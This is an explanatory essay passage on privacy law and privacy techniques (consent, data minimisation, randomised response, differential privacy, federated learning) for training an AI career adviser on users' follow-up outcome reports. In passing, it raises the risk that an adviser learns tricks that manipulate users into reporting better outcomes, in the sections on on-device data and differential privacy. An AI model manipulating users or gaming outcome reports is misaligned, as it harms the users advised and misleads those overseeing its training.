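The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from later using it in ways that are incompatible with those purposes. If a user describes a job offer to get advice, then contacting them in week 8, testing a model on their reply and training a model on it are further purposes, so the developer should name each one in week 0. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection*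 explains that later use for scientific research or statistics does not count as incompatible, but it is doubtful whether training a commercial adviser qualifies as either.

The Irish regulator also says that, under data minimisation, a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means, and should store the data for as short a time as possible. Thomas Helbing's *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)* adds that the company must erase the data once it has achieved the purpose. The chance that a report might be useful for the next model is therefore a poor reason to keep it.

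Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the GDPR bans processing such data outside narrowly defined exceptions, such as explicit consent. Career questions can easily contain this kind of data, for instance when someone wants to leave a job because of panic attacks or because the boss dislikes the union.

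People can also demand that a company delete their data. According to ISW Legal's *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, this right applies when they withdraw consent or the company no longer needs the data, among other cases. The legal text, which DATUREX reproduces, makes an exception for research and statistics that deletion would seriously impair.

In the United States, the Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) covers health data held by companies outside the medical system, such as apps and websites. Several of its rules bear directly on follow-ups:

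- Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and neither does agreement obtained through a deceptive design.
- A company needs consent to collect health data for a specified purpose, unless it needs the data to provide a service that the person has requested.
- Using the data for a purpose that the company hasn't disclosed requires new consent.
- Health data includes conclusions about someone's health that a company draws from other information, including by machine learning.
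- Deletion must reach archives and backups, and the company must tell everyone with whom it shared the data.

Counsel Stack's *Wash. Rev. Code § 19.373.030* (2026) had the same wording for the rule on consent to collection. If the career adviser's developer infers from a week-8 reply that a user is depressed, that inference is probably health data. Read literally, the law requires consent from the person whose health the data describes, so a user who mentions a partner's illness can't consent on the partner's behalf. The law exempts research in the public interest that an independent ethics board approves and monitors. A published trial of advice might qualify, but routine training of a product probably wouldn't.

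### A change to the GDPR that is not yet law

On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a position on amending the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amendment would let companies develop and run AI systems with personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Companies would still have to weigh this interest against those of the people whose data they use, who could object. Many AI companies already rely on legitimate interest, but its use for training is legally disputed.

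Training material would be allowed to contain special categories of data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would hardly help a developer who follows up on medical advice, because asking someone in week 8 whether their depression has improved means deliberately collecting health data.

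The European Parliament still has to agree to the proposal. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position and that Parliament was expected to settle its own in February. That date may slip because divisions in Parliament's largest group have paused its negotiations, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*. The privacy organisation noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the governments' text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The existing rules apply until the institutions agree.

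### How much of the link each method needs

Credit assignment requires linking outcomes to advice, and privacy rules push developers to cut that link. But the methods in earlier sections differ greatly in how much of the link they need.

| Use of the week-8 report | What the developer must keep with it |
|---|---|
| Comparing two styles in a randomised trial | The letter A or B |
| Checking whether a style harms people with little savings | The letter and a rough savings band |
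| Correcting an ordinary log for confounding | The letter and the probability that this user would get that style |
| Reusing old reports for a new model | The prompt, the response and its old probability |
| Crediting single turns | The whole conversation |
| Having a reviewer mark what the adviser should have asked | The whole conversation and details of what happened later |

A randomised trial needs the least personal data, because the developer can compare group averages without knowing anything about a user's savings or marriage. Assigning credit to individual turns needs the most, and the developer would be keeping intimate conversations for a method that may give noisy results. That is a good reason to start with trials and collect whole conversations only when a specific question requires them.

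### Asking for consent and collecting less

The developer should ask for consent separately from the terms of use, and let people agree to a follow-up without agreeing to training. It should ask before the assistant's first response. If the assistant asks at the end, the style of its answer can affect who agrees, and the groups that received each style will no longer be alike. Asking for consent this way reduces the sample. If a quarter of users agree and 60% of those reply, the developer has to ask 7,200 users per style to get 1,080 reports.

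Next, the developer should choose the least detailed outcome that still answers the question. A button for "content" or "not content" is enough to compare the styles. With an open text box, users may disclose sensitive details about other people, such as a manager's drinking. But without the text, the developer won't learn, for example, that the firm lost its largest client or that the user did the opposite of what the assistant suggested. A few fixed questions, such as whether the user read the notice period, recover some of this information without collecting a detailed personal account.

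### Separating and deleting the data

One system can hold the email address and a random code, while another holds the code, the style and the answer. Staff who analyse the results never see a name. This loses almost no training signal, but it protects people only if the rest of the record doesn't identify them. A conversation about being the only vet on a small island identifies its author even without an email address. The reports also remain personal data under the GDPR as long as the developer can match the codes to people.

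Deletion dates shorten the period in which a leak could do damage. The developer could delete the addresses in week 10, after one reminder, and the conversations as soon as the analysis is finished. But in the earlier example, style A overtook style B after six months, and a developer who had deleted the addresses in week 10 would not find out. Users could agree in advance to a second follow-up, with a later deletion date. Once the matching codes are deleted, the developer also can't find a particular user's report to delete it, unless the user has kept a copy of the code.

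Courts can override deletion dates, so data is safer if the developer never collects it. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case.

Deleting someone's data also doesn't undo the training already done on it. According to ztfr.eu, the right to object becomes largely theoretical once a person's data has gone into a model, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. The developer can make withdrawal more meaningful by training in scheduled rounds and telling users the date of the next one. If someone withdraws before that date, their data doesn't affect the model. This slows learning, but a few more weeks make little difference when outcomes already take eight weeks to appear.

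### Leaving the data on the phone

The user's phone could store the conversation, ask the question in week 8 and send the developer only the style and the answer. For more detailed training, it could use federated learning, which means calculating how the model's weights should change and sending that update instead of the text. The largest models don't fit on a phone, so this method suits a small reward model better than the assistant itself. An update can still reveal parts of the text used to calculate it, so the server should have access only to the sum of updates from many phones.

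Over eight weeks, some users will lose or replace their phones, and their reports will go missing. A more serious problem is that nobody can follow the previous section's recommendation to read the conversations for signs of manipulation. A developer could read those of a small group of volunteers, but the users most susceptible to manipulation may not be among them.

### Counting without reading

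Clio, the tool behind the study by Sharma and colleagues, lets analysts discover patterns without opening a chat, including patterns they hadn't thought to look for. A model extracts features such as the topic from each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. A model then describes each group without private details, and the tool removes groups that are too small before any analyst sees the results.

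Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next, as outcome training requires. A developer could attach users' week-8 answers to their conversations inside a tool that releases only totals, for example that 224 of 400 users whom the assistant asked about savings said they were content. These totals are enough to guide changes to the assistant's instructions, but they don't give a reward for any particular response.

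Totals can also reveal individual answers. If the developer publishes a total for 400 users, and then another after one of them withdraws, the difference is that person's answer. Adding random noise to the totals prevents this.

### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed a simple way to add noise in 1965, for surveys on embarrassing subjects. In the version here, the user's phone sends their true answer with a probability of 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. The developer never learns which of the two happened. If p is the true share of content users, the share who appear content is

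reported share = ¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + ½p

so the developer can recover the true share:

p = 2 × reported share − ½

Style A's true 50% produces a reported 50%, and style B's 56% produces 53%. Doubling 53% and subtracting 50 gives 56% again.

Each answer reveals fairly little on its own. Suppose a style B user's phone sends "not content". The message raises the chance that this user is discontented from 44% to 70%, because a discontented user's phone is three times as likely to send it as a contented user's. The natural logarithm of that ratio, ln 3 ≈ 1.1, is the privacy parameter ε (epsilon). A smaller ε means stronger protection.

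The price is that the gap between the styles shrinks from 6 points to 3. By the formula from the section on trials, the number of reports rises about fourfold:

n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2491) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,350

| Chance of sending the true answer | ε | Reported gap | Reports needed per style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No protection | 6 points | 1,080 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 4.8 points | 1,700 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 3 points | 4,350 |
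| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 points | 27,200 |

If one user in five replies, the 75% version needs about 21,750 conversations per style, which is feasible for a large assistant but not for a small one. The developer can also train on the noisy answers by counting each reported "content" as 1.5 and each "not content" as −0.5. These rewards average 1 for users who are content and 0 for those who aren't, although each one is much less informative.

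Rare harms are the hardest to detect with randomised response. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 120,000 randomised reports per model instead of 2,300 honest ones, because a quarter of the unharmed users now appear to have been harmed. If the phone draws new noise each time it answers the same question, five answers can change the odds on the true answer by a factor of up to 3⁵ = 243, so it should draw once and repeat the result. Randomised response also hides only the answer, so a developer who stores the conversation still knows that the user asked about leaving their job.

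### Differentially private training

Randomised response is an example of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what others see. For a trained model, take two sets of training data that differ only in one user's records. For every possible group of resulting models S,

P(model in S, with the user) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the user) + δ

and the same holds with the two sets swapped. Here δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1, including the user can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance.

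Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns from each batch of data:

1. Calculate the change to the weights that each user's data calls for.
2. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size, so that no user counts for too much.
3. Add up the changes and add random noise to the total.
4. Update the model, and keep track of how much privacy each step uses up.

Suppose each user's contribution is limited to a size of 1, and the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 1. If 1,000 users' data push the model in the same direction, their total can reach 1,000, and the noise is tiny by comparison. A single user's contribution is at most about the size of the noise. With only ten users in a batch, the noise can hide much of what they have in common. The method therefore works well for frequent patterns, such as the benefit of asking about savings, and poorly for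 unusual contracts or rare illnesses.

The guarantee covers the finished model but not the logs the developer trained it on, which employees, hackers and courts can still get at. It also depends on what counts as one person's data. If the developer protects single conversations at ε = 1 and someone has had ten, the limit is a factor of 2.7 for each conversation but about 22,000 for all ten together. If 12 employees each describe the same manager, protecting each employee's data doesn't protect what they all say about the manager.

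Differential privacy does not prevent a model from drawing correct conclusions about someone from general patterns. A model that has learned from other people which questions tend to precede a divorce can guess that a new user's marriage is in trouble, even if that user's data was never in the training set. Differential privacy also doesn't protect against manipulation. If a trick leads thousands of users to report better outcomes, the model can still learn it despite the added noise, because the pattern is so common.

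### Is this surveillance?

One objection to training on long-term outcomes is that an assistant that asks how a divorce turned out is practising surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimise for engagement without any audit. They want follow-ups to collect as little as possible, and they want providers to disclose what each mode of an assistant is optimised for, so that auditors can compare its behaviour with the stated aim.

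The reply is a good argument for auditing engagement data, but it doesn't show that adding outcome data is harmless. A record that someone opened an app 40 times reveals less than a record that they left their husband and regret it. A developer that adds follow-ups to everything it already collects will certainly know more about its users, but one that stops training on return visits, deletes those records and collects follow-ups instead might know less overall.

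Anderson and colleagues go beyond follow-ups and propose a well-being mode that would monitor users for signs such as growing distress, disrupted sleep or work, and reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. This could help someone in a crisis, but the assistant would be continuously assessing the user's mental state. People should be able to agree to a single question in week 8 without also agreeing to this monitoring.

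### People who don't want to report

Voluntary follow-ups leave out people with good reasons not to respond. Someone whose partner reads their messages can't safely receive an email about a separation. A person without a work permit may not want any record of a job. The absence of such users is worse than ordinary non-response because they may need different advice from everyone else.

Suppose a fifth of the career adviser's users want to leave because a manager is harassing them. Compared with style A, style B's questions delay these users' departure and lower their contentment by 10 points, but raise everyone else's contentment by 10 points. The average effect is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6 points, as before. If half of the other users agree to a follow-up but only 5% of the harassed users do, harassed users make up 2.4% of the reports. The measured effect is then +9.5 points, and about 26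 of 1,080 reports per style come from the users style B harms.

Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only among those who agreed. Paying people to reply works well against ordinary non-response, but it is less attractive here. It puts more pressure on those who need the money, and no reasonable payment makes up for the risk that a violent partner sees the message.

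Randomised answers and follow-ups that appear only when the user opens the app may persuade some of them to take part. For the rest, the developer can ask people who work with harassed employees or migrants to judge the advice. It can also avoid applying the style that worked best among volunteers to users whose situations the volunteers don't represent. The assistant can often recognise such a situation from the conversation, without storing anything about the outcome.
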